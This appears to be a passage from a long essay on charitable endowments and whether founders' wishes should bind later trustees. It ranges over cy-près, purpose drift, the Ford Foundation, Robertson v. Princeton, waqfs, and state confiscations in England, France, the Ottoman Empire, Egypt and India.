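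Maryland's highest court reached a better result for the public in 2002, when it removed a racial restriction from a gift to a nursing home and let the home keep the money. The donor had left the money for white patients and directed that it go to another charity if the gift failed. At the school that Milton and Catherine Hershey founded in Pennsylvania, courts used cy-près itself to remove limits on the pupils' race and sex.

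### Whether founders' wishes should last

The French economist and official Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot made the classic case against permanent endowments in "Fondation", an article in the *Encyclopédie* (1757). He argued that founders could not foresee what society would need, and that even a good foundation decayed as later managers lost the founder's enthusiasm. In his view, individuals had rights that society must respect, but foundations existed only to serve society and should end when they stopped being useful. If every person who ever lived had kept a tomb, he wrote, the living would have to dig up the tombs to find land to farm. He concluded that governments could redirect or abolish old foundations.

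John Stuart Mill wanted to limit founders' control without abolishing endowments. In an essay on corporation and church property (1833), he argued that a founder's instructions should bind people only as long as a sensible person could foresee events, and that the state should then be free to choose a better use for the property. But he thought the state should reserve it for lasting public benefits such as education, and compensate people already living on the income. In "Endowments" (1869), he defended private foundations because they could support useful ideas that neither the public nor the government yet wanted to pay for.

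Mill's position is more persuasive than Turgot's, because it gives founders time to try out an unpopular idea and protects people who depend on the income. But it relies on the state to spend the money well, and founders have good reason to fear that a government able to redirect any endowment that is old enough will use this power to reward its friends.

Defenders of founders' wishes argue that a gift with conditions is a promise, and that people will give less if courts let charities break it. Chief Justice John Marshall, whom Dale (2017) quotes, wrote two centuries ago that donors gave partly because they expected their arrangements to last. Eason, in *Motive, Duty, and the Management of Restricted Charitable Gifts*, describes a bargain in which society lets donors control property forever because they devote it to the public good. Under that bargain, donors also accept the risk that a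 court will one day change the terms.

Eason also asks why donors restrict their gifts. Some want to support a particular cause or stop managers from straying. Others want to preserve their own views of public policy, or enjoy the power. These motives do not deserve equal weight. A rule that stops managers from diverting money can protect the beneficiaries as well as the founder, but a founder's enjoyment of power gives people born a century later little reason to follow her restrictions.

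Modern reformers have tried to write such distinctions into law. Gary cites a proposal by the law professor Alex Johnson to keep the existing test for the period of the rule against perpetuities and then apply a much looser one. This is close to Mill's idea. Leslie would go further and have restrictions expire after a set period. Gary wants courts to give more weight to public benefit. Tait would borrow contract law's emphasis on keeping promises and property law's test of whether an owner can still get a reasonable return.

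Lopez thinks reform has gone too far towards the public interest. He would have courts presume that a founder cared only about the purpose she named, unless the trustees proved otherwise. He accepts that courts would then refuse more petitions, but expects clearer law and lower legal costs. The Fisk case partly supports his concern about costs, since the parties fought for years over what O'Keeffe had intended. However, his presumption would also give distant heirs more reason to go to court, because they would be more likely to win the property.

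### Would looser rules reduce giving?

Writing about the Buck case in 1987, Dale knew of no data on whether looser rules discouraged donors. He suggested finding out whether giving had fallen in Britain after Parliament greatly expanded cy-près in 1960. Tait reports that in 2016, when many states had already adopted the Uniform Trust Code, Americans gave $389 billion to charity, 4.2 percent more than the year before. These totals do not settle the question, because many gifts have no lasting conditions and total giving depends heavily on incomes. A better test would compare large restricted gifts in states that adopted the code with those in similar states that did not.

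There is some evidence that donors' advisers care whether a charity can change a gift's purpose. Buck's lawyer, John Elliott Cook, testified that he would not have recommended the San Francisco Foundation if he had known that its rules allowed it to change donors' purposes without going to court. Charities seem to have believed that donors cared too. A few months after the Buck ruling, a national group of community foundations, which hold gifts for particular areas, advertised that they would always carry out a donor's original purpose, without mentioning that they usually had the power to change it. But Cook was talking about recommending a different trustee, not about advising Buck to give less. Donors who distrust one charity can give to another, so their distrust need not reduce total giving.

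Even if looser rules reduced giving, they could still do more good than harm. Suppose that a fifth of all endowment money is tied to outdated purposes and does half as much good as it could. Strict rules then waste a tenth of the potential benefit. If looser rules recovered all of that benefit, giving would have to fall by more than 10 percent before the public was worse off.

Donors probably also care how soon a court might step in. The San Francisco Foundation filed its petition less than nine years after Buck's death, when her lawyer was still alive to oppose it. Barnes had been dead for 53 years when Ott approved the move. A donor who expected a challenge within ten years might well give the money to someone else, but few are likely to withhold a gift because a judge might change their plans a century after they die.

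## How purposes drift without a court's decision

Trustees usually need a court's permission only when they want to do something the founder's words don't cover. Suppose a founder leaves money in 1900 for "the education of deserving young people" in her city, and her first trustees pay for labourers' sons to learn a trade. In 1930 their successors add fees at the local grammar school. By 1960 most of the money goes on university scholarships. By 1990 it goes mainly on postgraduate research, and a labourer's son who wants to learn a trade can no longer get help. An attorney general would have found no breach in any of those years, because everyone who received a grant was a young person whom the trustees thought deserving.

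An endowment's purpose drifts when its actual use gradually moves away from what its founder intended. Broad wording makes this possible, because nobody can prove that a trustee has broken instructions that allow almost anything. Tait notes in *The Secret Economy of Charitable Giving* that some private foundations have purposes broad enough to give them the greatest possible freedom in spending.

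Boards that fill their own vacancies tend to pick people their current members respect. Those members may never have met the founder, so they compare candidates with themselves. Large endowments also hire professional staff, who decide which proposals the trustees see. A specialist in education policy may believe that research does more good than apprenticeships, and her next employer will judge her by her profession's standards rather than the founder's.

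Endowments often need outsiders' approval too. In 1905 Andrew Carnegie endowed pensions for professors but excluded colleges under church control. Several colleges cut ties with their founding churches so that their staff could qualify. Finally, trustees usually compare this year's budget with last year's rather than with the deed. If the trustees in the example had proposed in 1930 to move all the money from apprenticeships to research, someone would probably have objected.

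### An illustrative model

Suppose the first board would make the same choices as the founder, the whole board changes every ten years, and each new board keeps 90 percent of its predecessor's agreement with her. After a century, or ten successions, about 35 percent of the agreement remains (0.9^10). If each board kept 99 percent, about 90 percent would remain, so the result depends heavily on the share each board keeps, which nobody has measured.

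The calculation also assumes that each board learns the founder's wishes only from the board before it, and that no board returns to her wishes once it has drifted from them. Real trustees can reread the deed. If each board lost 10 percent of the agreement it inherited, but then recovered a fifth of all the agreement lost since the founding, agreement would level off at about 71 percent. A clearly written purpose would help boards recover agreement, as would a supervisor who checked spending against the deed, or trustees chosen by someone outside the board.

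Low agreement is not always a failure, because the founder might have changed her mind too if she had lived to see what the trustees saw.

### Betrayal, adaptation and moral improvement

To judge a change to a founder's plans, one can start by writing down whom the founder meant to help and what they were to receive. If the same people still receive the same benefit in a different way, the trustees have only adapted the means. People who complain of drift often treat every departure from the plans as a betrayal, including changes of this kind.

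If who benefits or what they receive has changed, the next question is whether keeping the founder's terms would have wronged someone. Girard College wronged Black orphans by excluding them. Admitting them was a moral improvement on the founder's terms, and the college went on housing and teaching poor children. Trustees betray the purpose if the old terms wronged nobody, or if they change far more than is needed to right the wrong, even when they mean well and the new spending is useful.

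The test is deliberately strict about claims of moral improvement, since trustees who prefer a new cause will usually think it morally better. It also helps to ask who gained, because a change that saves the trustees' institution money deserves more suspicion than one that costs it money. The test can't settle cases where the founder never made clear whom she meant to help.

### Schools for poor scholars

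William of Wykeham, the bishop of Winchester, founded Winchester College in 1382 to give 70 "poor and needy" scholars a free education. His statutes also let in up to ten sons of noble or influential families, provided they cost the college nothing. Scholars could go on to New College, Oxford, which he had founded for them. Henry VI followed the same plan when he founded Eton in 1440.

By the early nineteenth century, boys from comfortable families held Winchester's free places. Henry Brougham, a member of Parliament who led an inquiry into the education of the poor, reported in an 1818 open letter to the lawyer Samuel Romilly that each scholar still swore at fifteen that he had no more than about £3 6s. a year to spend. But the scholars paid the masters ten guineas a year, and their other expenses averaged more than £50. The statutes also required the college to expel any boy who came into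 property worth £5 a year, but the college had raised this limit to £66 13s. 4d. to allow for the fall in the value of money.

Raising the limit was a fair adaptation, since it roughly matched the rise in prices since Wykeham's time. Raised in the same proportion, the spending limit would have been about £44, but the average scholar was spending more than £60. The property rule also applied to the boy rather than his family, so a rich man's son could satisfy it until he inherited. The college kept its oath and its rules, but the free places went to people Wykeham had not meant to help, which by the test above was a betrayal. The masters also gained, because poor boys could not have paid them ten guineas a year.

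The founder's words made the change at Harrow easier to defend. John Lyon, a farmer, set up the school in 1572 for boys of his parish, but he let the schoolmaster take paying pupils from elsewhere. These pupils came to dominate the school. In 1810 parishioners asked the Court of Chancery to intervene, and lost.

In the mid-nineteenth century, reformers opened scholarships at the leading schools to competitive examination. This was fairer than letting the fellows choose boys they knew, but it favoured families who could pay for years of Latin and Greek lessons. Winchester and Eton now charge full fees of more than £50,000 a year, although both give bursaries to some poorer pupils. Winchester has admitted girls to its sixth form since 2022, which was a moral improvement and took nothing from Wykeham's poor scholars.

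### The Ford Foundation

Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. According to the foundation, he chartered it for "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". After both men died in the 1940s, their bequests made it the largest philanthropy in the world. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, and the other trustees commissioned a study of what to do with the money. In 1949 they unanimously adopted its advice to work internationally to reduce poverty and promote peace, democracy and education.

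Ford also gave up his family's control of the foundation. In 1948 he signed a document that left him and his brother with two votes on a board of 16, according to Capital Research Center's *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (2018), a conservative critique of the foundation. He told a congressional committee in 1952 that it would hardly be right for one family to decide how to spend so much money. Dwight Macdonald reported in *Ford Foundation* that by 1954 about forty staff members had some say in the foundation's giving, which was $67.8 million that year.

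Ford resigned in a letter to his fellow trustees dated 11 December 1976, which made the front page of the *New York Times* the following January. He called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and wrote that it was hard to find any recognition of this in its work. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* notes that he also praised the foundation's "magnificent record of achievement" and had other complaints. He thought the staff were turning inward and, with half the income, were tackling as many problems as they had a decade or more earlier.

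Fleishman (2018), in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, argues that the Ford Foundation's trustees can't have departed from the donor's intent because no donor had stated a concrete intent. Capital Research Center replies that Ford resigned largely over donor intent, and cites the Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit as an example. In 1973 the foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy, told the family that hospitals were not part of its programme. He eventually gave way, and the hospital received $100 million.

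The hospital was one of the causes Henry Ford supported most generously in his lifetime, so he would probably have wanted the grant. But he had not required it, and it was larger than the foundation's entire 1976 income of $86.4 million. Fleishman is right that the charter was too broad for anyone to prove a betrayal, but the family may still have had wishes that the foundation could disappoint.

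Henry Ford II, an heir and trustee rather than the founder, blamed himself for the family's loss of control. "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board," he said in 1973. In 1978, according to Capital Research Center's *Ford Abandons Detroit*, he told a reporter he wished he had split the money equally among the hospital, the family's museums and a smaller foundation. The Ford case therefore fits the model badly, because the family lost control mainly through one deliberate decision rather than a long series of small ones.

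The letter had little effect on the people it criticised. Winfrey (1977) reported in *Mid life crisis at the Ford* that staff discussed it widely but reached no consensus, and that many thought Ford should have stayed on the board to fight for his views. Bundy praised Ford for broadening the board so that it could not do only what he liked.

Later leaders reinterpreted the letter. Ford had asked the trustees and staff to consider how the foundation might "strengthen and improve" the economic system that had produced it. In 2015 the foundation's president, Darren Walker, cited these words to support a new focus on inequality. A critic could call this drift, but the charter does not rule it out.

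The foundation also moved back towards the family. It gave organisations in Detroit only $698,000 in 2005, but after the city went bankrupt in 2013 it invested nearly $380 million in Detroit and in institutions connected with the Fords. In 2019 it appointed Ford's grandson to the board (Ford and Walker, *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended their estrangement*, a joint account by the family and the foundation). Boards can therefore recover some of the lost agreement, although in this case it took about forty years and happened only after the city's bankruptcy.

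### Robertson v. Princeton

Marie Robertson, an heir to the A&P supermarket fortune, gave much more specific instructions. She created the Robertson Foundation in 1961 with the gift that later led to the Princeton lawsuit. Its only purpose was to support a graduate school within Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School. Under the foundation's certificate of incorporation, the school was to prepare students for "careers in government service", especially in international affairs, according to Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008). The university appointed four of the foundation's seven trustees and the family appointed three. Federal tax law required the university to have the majority.

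The graduate programme shared teachers and buildings with the rest of the university, so in 1965 the board adopted a formula of charges and credits that left room for disagreement. In Princeton University's *Excerpts from Princeton’s March 13 filings* (2006), its lawyers defended the formula as a "fair approximation" of the programme's cost. If a professor earning $100,000 spends half her time teaching future diplomats, but the university charges the foundation for 60 percent of her salary, the university saves $10,000 a year. An outsider would struggle to show that 60 percent was unreasonable.

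In July 2002 Robertson's son William and other relatives sued, after opposing a plan to let Princeton's investment company manage the foundation's money. They alleged that Princeton had never been serious about training people for federal service. An expert they hired calculated that $207 million had been spent outside the foundation's mission, and that the money would have grown to more than $500 million if it had stayed invested. They also complained that the university had taken $13 million in 2001 for Wallace Hall, a building the Wilson School shared with other social science programmes (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Terms of Endowment*, 2007).

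Princeton replied that over the decades it had charged $235 million less than the certificate allowed. It admitted some mistakes. In 2007 it returned $782,375 it had spent on graduate students in economics, politics and sociology, because it had not adequately disclosed this spending. It also pointed out that William Robertson had sat on the board since 1974 without objecting to the accounts. He said he had not realised how much money was being misdirected until his lawyers examined the records.

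Before the trial, Judge Neil Shuster decided to apply the more flexible standards of corporate law rather than trust law, the Indiana University McKinney School of Law reported. He would defer to the university's trustees unless the family showed a failure of care, loyalty or good faith. He ordered Princeton to repay only $62,500 immediately (Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Robertson case cleared for trial*). But he left the larger claims for trial and would not rule out taking the money from Princeton in "the most egregious and nefarious of circumstances".

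The parties settled in December 2008, six weeks before the trial was due. According to its accounts, the Robertson Foundation had been worth a little over $900 million in June, before that autumn's market crash. It agreed to pay $40 million towards the family's legal costs, and $50 million plus interest to a new foundation that would train students for government. Princeton's own legal costs came to more than $40 million, and the Robertson Foundation had to pay whatever the insurers did not. Lawyers may therefore have received more of the endowment than the new foundation did.

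Princeton kept the rest of the money. The Robertson Foundation dissolved, so the family lost its three seats. The university promised to use the money for the original purpose "as understood and interpreted by Princeton" (Princeton University, *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds*, 2008). In *Why the University settled* (2008), Princeton's president, Tilghman, told staff and alumni that the transfer of this money to the university was the most important part of the agreement.

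The changes in the Robertson case deserve different judgments. Hiring Princeton's investment company adapted the means, and the fund grew by more than $300 million under its management while still paying for the school. Spending on students with no connection to government careers departed from the purpose. It also saved the university money, and nothing wrong with the gift's terms required it. The case never went to trial, so nobody established how much of the $207 million was spent this way.

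Princeton's defence also included a small example of drift. It described the Wilson School as a national leader in placing graduates in "government and nonprofit" jobs, although the certificate mentioned only government. Princeton could therefore count a graduate who joined a charity as a success, though it is not clear that Robertson would have.

### Spending everything by a fixed date

A founder can limit drift by limiting how many times the trustees are replaced. After Ford's resignation, the chemicals and munitions manufacturer John Olin told his foundation's trustees he had decided that all its money would be spent within their working lives. The foundation made its last grants in 2005. In the illustrative model, a foundation that replaces its board every ten years would have 59 percent agreement after 50 years and 35 percent after 100.

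More founders now seem to be choosing this course. In a 2004 survey that Tait cites, 69 percent of foundations expected to last forever, 9 percent did not, and 22 percent were undecided. A different survey of 524 family foundations in 2025 found that 13 percent had a limited life, up four percentage points in ten years, and that more than a quarter were considering it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Is More Urgent Than Today?* (2025) reports that founders' main reasons include fear that later generations will ignore their wishes and a desire to help people sooner. The Gates Foundation plans to close at the end of 2045.

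These figures describe founders' plans and don't measure whether foundations with an end date are more faithful to their founders' purposes. Capital Research Center argues that the time limit on Olin's foundation made it more effective, because it could spend more each year than a perpetual one. But Olin also chose trustees who shared his views, so one can't credit the time limit alone.

The obvious drawback of spending an endowment down is that people born later get nothing directly. Inside Philanthropy's *In Defense of the Forever Foundation* compares the roughly $4 billion that the Fords left with the more than $50 billion, in today's money, that their foundation has since given away. That comparison favours perpetual foundations too much, because it leaves out any lasting good the money might have done if given earlier. A stronger argument for perpetual foundations is that some work takes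 decades. The Ford Family Foundation, a funder in rural Oregon, has spent 20 years working with parents who had lost their children to the welfare system and got them back, and few other funders there would have stayed as long.

A foundation's closing date can also move the problem of drift to other charities. The Leon Levine Foundation has $2 billion and plans to close within 50 years. It is considering gifts to create endowments at other charities, whose boards would then choose their own successors.

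### Giving someone else a reason to object

Reserving rights for the founder's family did not work well at Princeton. The Robertsons had three board seats and access to the accounts, but they raised no formal dispute for 41 years. They then funded their lawsuit through another family charity, the Banbury Fund, whose assets fell from about $50 million to less than $20 million during the case. The heirs also wanted to use the money for students at other universities, although the certificate named only Princeton. A family can drift from a founder's wishes as easily as a board can. It can also give up control voluntarily, as Henry Ford II did.

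Another remedy is to name a rival charity that takes the property if the trustees break the terms. The rival has a reason to watch them and may have the money to sue. The Robertson case suggests how strong that reason can be. William Robertson approached more than ten universities about how they might use Princeton's endowment, and a dean at Texas A&M hoped for a share. But the rival would still have to prove a breach, and because it would profit from doing so, it may also bring weak claims. Judges may not enforce the transfer either. In the Maryland nursing home case, the charity the donor had named as the alternative received nothing.

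Of these cases, the new Robertson Foundation for Government is the closest to a working rival. It has the same charter as the original foundation but no connection with Princeton, according to The NonProfit Times' *Princeton, Foundation Settle Donor Intent Case*. Because it was created by a settlement rather than a clause in the gift, it has no right to the rest of the endowment if Princeton drifts further. But the public can compare it with Princeton's programme.

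Periodic outside review is better suited to catching slow drift, because a reviewer can compare spending with the deed before anyone has broken a rule. How well it works depends on the reviewer's independence and powers. In the 1970s a Ford Foundation committee commissioned 45 essays from outside consultants on the foundation's future, and one staff member called the result a ratification of the status quo. The Bishop Estate's trustees ignored a court-appointed reviewer for years.

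Parliament's review of the English schools was far more effective. A royal commission investigated nine leading schools from 1861 to 1864, and the Public Schools Act 1868 then forced seven of them to reform their governing bodies. But the commissioners applied the standards of their own time and favoured examinations over reserving places for the poor.

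## Why states confiscate endowments, and what protects them

When Parliament reformed the English public schools in 1868, it let them keep their property, but a state that can rewrite an endowment's rules can often take its land too. Adıgüzel and Kuran think the first waqfs, which date from about the eighth century, probably arose because high officials in the Islamic empire wanted a safe place to put their wealth. Rulers paid these officials mostly in grants of land, and an official who fell from favour could lose everything.

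### The bargain behind the waqf

A ruler could promise to leave an official's property alone, but he could break the promise whenever he ran short of money, which is also why rulers had trouble borrowing. Kuran argues that the waqf made the promise credible, which to economists means that the ruler would lose more by breaking it than he would gain. Muslims regarded endowed property as sacred, so a ruler who seized it would look impious and weaken his claim to rule. Rulers and their officials also founded waqfs, so they did not want to undermine a rule that protected their own families.

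In return for this safety, owners funded mosques, fountains, schools and inns, which made the rulers more popular. People understood this bargain, though nobody had negotiated it. If a rich man founded no waqf, the ruler had a widely accepted excuse to confiscate his wealth.

Suppose an official owns land worth 10,000 coins and thinks there is an even chance that the ruler will one day seize it. If he keeps the land, his family can expect 5,000 coins' worth. If he endows it, spends 30 percent of the income on a fountain and leaves the rest to his family, they get the benefit of 7,000, provided the ruler respects the waqf. But if the chance of seizure is only 10 percent, keeping the land is worth 9,000 to them, more than the waqf. Gerber's research on seventeenth-century Bursa fits this reasoning. Confiscation was rare there, and only a small share of new waqfs were family waqfs. High officials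 in Istanbul were in much greater danger, which seems to have encouraged them to found more family waqfs.

Many founders also wanted to please God or impress their neighbours, and some wanted to avoid the Qur'an's inheritance rules, which reserve two-thirds of an estate for relatives in fixed shares. Between 1800 and 1860, 98 percent of family waqfs in Tripoli, in Lebanon, included daughters among the beneficiaries, compared with 12 percent in Nablus, in Palestine. Both towns were in the same empire, so local custom explains this difference better than fear of the ruler does.

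### Who founded waqfs, and what they gave in return

According to Yediyıldız, members of the ruling class founded 80 to 90 percent of the waqfs created in eighteenth-century Turkey. This class included officials, soldiers, judges, teachers and clerics. Adıgüzel and Kuran's Istanbul sample, which leaves out the sultans' circle, has a wider mix of founders:

| Founders of Istanbul waqfs, 1453–1923 | Share |
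|---|---|
| Men and women without titles | 26% |
| Titled women outside the sultan's household | 29% |
| Clerics, middle-ranking officers and successful merchants | 27% |
| Men of the high elite | 18% |

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because some Istanbul titles marked success in trade rather than a government post. The high elite still stands out, since it made up well under 1 percent of the city's population. Ozvar and Yildirim (2022), in *Long-Term changes in the creation of new cash Waqfs in Istanbul*, found from almost 4,500 deeds that women were also important founders of cash waqfs.

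Most founders in Adıgüzel and Kuran's sample gave the public little in return for protection. About two-thirds of the waqfs supported their founders or the founders' relatives. Only 11 percent paid for a non-religious public service, 8 percent for education and 6 percent for help to the poor. Three-quarters of the non-religious services supplied water, and founders often placed the fountain near their own homes and ran pipes inside. Kuran's bargain therefore fits the great complexes of the sultans' circle, such as Hurrem's in Jerusalem, better than it fits an ordinary waqf.

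*Re-thinking Waqfs*, a conference paper on sixteenth-century records from one Istanbul district, disputes the view that waqfs basically served personal interests. It argues that waqf law took account of people's wish to provide for themselves. A fountain could serve both the founder's kitchen and the street. A sample of the whole city is better evidence of how often founders helped strangers than the records of one district are.

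### Seizures that failed

In the two and a half centuries before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, six of its Mamluk rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs. They largely failed, mainly because judges resisted. The judges may have objected sincerely, but they also supervised waqfs, and many clerics lived on waqf income. A ruler's fear of looking impious probably protected waqfs best when influential people stood to lose money and were ready to accuse him.

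The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II had more success at first. In the 1470s he turned hundreds of villages that belonged to waqfs into state property to pay for his army and an unusually large building programme. Anger at the seizures influenced the struggle for the throne after his death, and his son Bayezid II gave the villages back, but by then the state had collected their income for years.

Rulers could also deny that a property was a genuine waqf. They were sometimes right, because officials endowed land they had taken from the state or from other people to make their ownership look respectable. After the Ottomans conquered Egypt, they announced that they would respect every lawful waqf, but they required documents proving each one's status and used this rule to claim a substantial amount of property. Even so, Adıgüzel and Kuran conclude that rulers rarely seized waqfs before the eighteenth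 century.

### The English monasteries and chantries

Henry VIII had less reason to worry about looking impious, because in 1534 Parliament recognised him as head of the English Church. The next year his officials surveyed the Church's wealth. The monasteries had a net income of about £136,000 a year, while the Crown's ordinary revenue was around £100,000. Other officials toured the monasteries and collected reports of sexual misconduct.

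In 1536 Parliament gave Henry VIII the monasteries with incomes below £200 a year, on the grounds that monks in small houses lived sinfully. Parliament praised the larger houses in the same act, but Henry had taken those too by 1540. Most abbots surrendered their houses nominally by choice but under pressure from his officials, and in 1539 the government executed three abbots for treason. Many people had criticised monks before Henry needed their land, but his government clearly also went looking for scandal. In the autumn of 1536, about 30,000 rebels in northern England demanded that the monasteries be restored, among other things. Henry made promises until the rebels went home, and later executed their leaders.

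Most monks received pensions, typically about £5 a year, and abbots received far more. The poor who had depended on the monasteries for alms received no compensation.

By Henry's death in 1547 the Crown had raised about £1.3 million from the property and sold perhaps two-thirds of the land, largely to pay for wars with France and Scotland. The sales made the confiscation very hard to undo. When Mary I brought England back to Catholicism in the 1550s, the pope had to let the buyers keep their land because she needed the support of Parliament, where many of them sat. Bayezid had been able to return the villages his father confiscated because they had become state property.

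The Crown next took the chantries, endowments that paid a priest to say masses for the founder's soul, much as many Istanbul waqfs paid for prayers. In 1545 Parliament let Henry take chantries, citing the cost of his wars and complaints that private people were already taking the property. He died before taking many. In 1547 Edward VI's government obtained a new act, which condemned the belief that masses could help the dead and promised to use the money for schools and the poor. The Crown took more than 2,000 chantries and chapels. It kept many of the schools that chantry priests had run open, but usually replaced their land with a fixed yearly payment, so inflation reduced what their income could buy.

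The 1545 act also endangered the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge, but they had friends at court, including the queen, Katherine Parr. Commissioners examined Cambridge's accounts and reported that most of its colleges were spending more than their income. Henry left the colleges alone and founded Trinity College, Cambridge, partly with former monastic property. The 1547 act exempted the universities' colleges, Winchester and Eton. The same governments, though short of money, spared endowments that had powerful friends and little surplus to take.

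### French church land

By 1788 debt payments made up about half of the French crown's spending. The Church owned perhaps a tenth of the country's land, and on 2 November 1789 the new National Assembly voted by 568 to 346 to put the Church's property "at the disposal of the nation". In return, the state would pay the clergy, maintain worship and help the poor.

Supporters argued, as Turgot had about foundations, that society could reclaim the Church's property. Jean-Sifrein Maury, a priest and deputy, replied that no one's property would be safe if the Assembly could take the Church's. But the clergy were divided. A bishop, Talleyrand, had proposed the measure, and the Assembly promised parish priests at least 1,200 livres a year, when many had been living on about 700.

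The Assembly issued notes called assignats, which holders could use to buy the land. The first issue was worth 400 million livres, but the Assembly and its successors printed so many more that the notes were almost worthless by 1796. In 1794 the state stopped paying the clergy and took the hospitals' property. In 1796 it had to return the unsold hospital property because it could not fund the hospitals itself. People who had depended on endowments now depended on a government that was running out of money. As in England, the buyers kept the land, which the pope accepted in his 1801 agreement with Napoleon.

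### How modern states took over waqfs

The Ottoman state usually left waqfs in existence and took control of their income. Around 1630 the palace adviser Koçi Bey urged the sultan to take over most of them. He argued that they existed to preserve family wealth and did little for charity. In the eighteenth century, according to Adıgüzel and Kuran, officials began to gain control through neighbourhood associations that were supposed to help waqfs in difficulty.

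After the reforms of 1839, the Ottoman government put the empire's waqfs under a single ministry, which could spend one waqf's income on another, or on something no founder had asked for. Over the following decades, the ministry spent waqf income on imperial parades, new palaces, streetcars and the repayment of foreign debt. The new government in Ankara set up its own waqf ministry in 1920, and the two ministries overlapped (*The History of Waqfs and Their Administration*, istanbultarihi.ist). When the Ankara ministry closed in March 1924, a government directorate took over the remaining waqfs.

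Egypt's government acted more directly, nationalising the land of all existing waqfs in 1812. But it still allowed people to found new ones, and rich Egyptians founded huge ones. Perhaps they thought that imperfect protection was better than none. In the 1860s the government ordered that the income of all charitable waqfs go into a common treasury, which it could spend where it saw fit. The military officers who took power in 1952 abolished family waqfs, and a year later gave a ministry the power to redirect the income of charitable ones.

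### What came before the seizures

| Property | Need for money | Loss of respect | Wealth at stake | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English monasteries | Royal revenue too small for Henry's ambitions | Reports of misconduct, which officials had sought out | More income than the Crown's ordinary revenue | Northern rebels, whom Henry defeated |
| English chantries | Costly wars | Protestants rejected masses for the dead | Thousands of mostly small endowments | Local and scattered |
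| French Church | Debt payments took half of spending | Critics attacked idle monks and rich bishops | Perhaps a tenth of the land | A divided clergy |
| Ottoman waqfs | Growing deficits | Corruption and obvious benefits to founders' families | A quarter to a third of real estate in many areas | Clerics who were losing wealth |

All of these endowments lost their property or income, so the table alone can't show which condition mattered most, but a comparison with endowments that survived can help. The Mamluk rulers also wanted money, and waqfs were rich in their time. Koçi Bey complained about waqfs two centuries before the great Ottoman takeover. The biggest difference between the endowments that survived and those in the table was in their defenders. The Mamluks faced determined judges and the English colleges had friends at court, while the defenders in each case in the table were weak,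 scattered or divided.

In *Economic Harbingers of Political Modernization*, Cansunar and Kuran (2019) support this explanation for the Ottoman case. They find that wealth was already shifting from Muslim clerics and other conservative groups to non-Muslims in the eighteenth century. But the takeovers also weakened the waqfs' defenders. Reformers wanted to control the waqfs partly because clerics lived on the income, and each takeover left the clerics less able to resist the next.

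### Did waqfs fail, or did states destroy them?

Kuran argues that the waqf system had lost legitimacy before states confiscated its property. In his account, people routinely broke waqf rules because the rules were fixed forever, and by the nineteenth century founders and mutawallis profited so obviously from waqfs that fewer people regarded them as pious works worth defending. Other scholars, including Cizakca, argue that modernising governments and European colonisers destroyed a system that was doing a great deal of good.

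The Istanbul deeds partly support each side. New waqfs of land and buildings became less common after about 1650, long before the state took over, which suggests that founders were already losing interest. But the founding of new cash waqfs peaked again around 1850, when the ministry was already in charge. Corruption was also much older than the collapse. In fourteenth-century Shiraz, in Iran, observers reported that corrupt mutawallis had taken over nearly all the assets of the city's 500 waqfs, but the wider waqf system lasted another five centuries.

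Algiers provides the best evidence that states could destroy waqfs that worked well. The managers of the waqf for Mecca and Medina that Hoexter studied had been enlarging its endowment for generations. France captured the city in July 1830 and, before the end of the year, ordered that waqf's property put under French administration. European governments also encouraged takeovers elsewhere, because their citizens wanted to buy waqf land and their lenders wanted the Ottoman state to repay its debts. However, neither Egypt nor the Ottoman Empire was under European rule at the time of Egypt's nationalisation of 1812 and the first Ottoman takeovers.

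Conquest is enough to explain what happened in Algiers. In Istanbul, corruption and rigidity probably left waqfs with fewer defenders, but the government took them to get their money and weaken the clerics. Kuran himself thinks that reformers exaggerated how inefficient waqfs were, and that the officials who replaced the mutawallis embezzled too. The opposing view is weakest where it claims that waqfs had made society more equal. Few ordinary Istanbul waqfs set out to help the poor, so founders' families and clerics probably bore most of the losses.

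Kuran suggests that the Ottoman government could have raised money without taking control of waqfs. It might have taxed the income of family waqfs like other private income, with relief for the social services they actually provided. But he doubts that reformers had much choice, because no religious scholar of the time offered a plan for modernising the waqf system.

### India's Waqf (Amendment) Act

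Regulation changes how trustees run an endowment and taxation takes part of its income, but confiscation takes its property. A state can achieve much the same effect by leaving the property in a waqf's name and spending the income on purposes other than the waqf's, as the Ottoman ministry did.

India's Waqf (Amendment) Act 2025 mainly regulates waqfs, but some of its rules could lead to seizure. State waqf boards can no longer declare a property to be a waqf on their own authority, and they must have non-Muslim members. A government official investigates disputes over whether a property is a waqf. According to the Tamil newspaper Theekkathir (2026), long use without written evidence is also no longer enough to claim a property as a waqf.

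The government says it wants to stop boards from claiming other people's land and to make waqfs more open and better run. It argues that managing property is a secular task, which a state may regulate. The poor returns reported by the Sachar Committee and the allegations in Karnataka give it reason to want reform. Opponents reply that the constitution lets religious groups manage their own affairs, and that several states require members of the boards overseeing Hindu temples to be Hindu. They also point out that many old mosques and graveyards have no deed.

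Registration has made missing documents an urgent problem. Under the act, a waqf that fails to register can lose the right to protect its property in court, unless a judge accepts its reasons for the delay. Shrivastava's *UMEED portal and the crisis of trust* reports that only 27 percent of waqf properties were on the government's new portal after the deadline passed in December 2025. The article adds that the state itself had registered only 1,083 deeds for about 872,000 properties, yet expected communities to prove that their land was not the government's. The government can answer that Indian law has required waqfs to register in some form for decades. Some boards have since made progress. Hindustan Times' *SC seeks Centre reply on Kerala Waqf Board plea* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Kerala's board asked for four more months to enter nearly 25,000 of its 60,000 properties. The board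 had presumably entered more than half by then.

The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether the act is constitutional. In September 2025 it refused to suspend the whole act but suspended several provisions, including one that required the founder of a waqf to have practised Islam for at least five years. It also limited non-Muslims to four seats on the national council and three of the eleven on each state board. Officials may still investigate whether a property belongs to the government, but the court suspended the clauses that gave their findings immediate effect, and the government may not evict the waqf until a tribunal rules on ownership.

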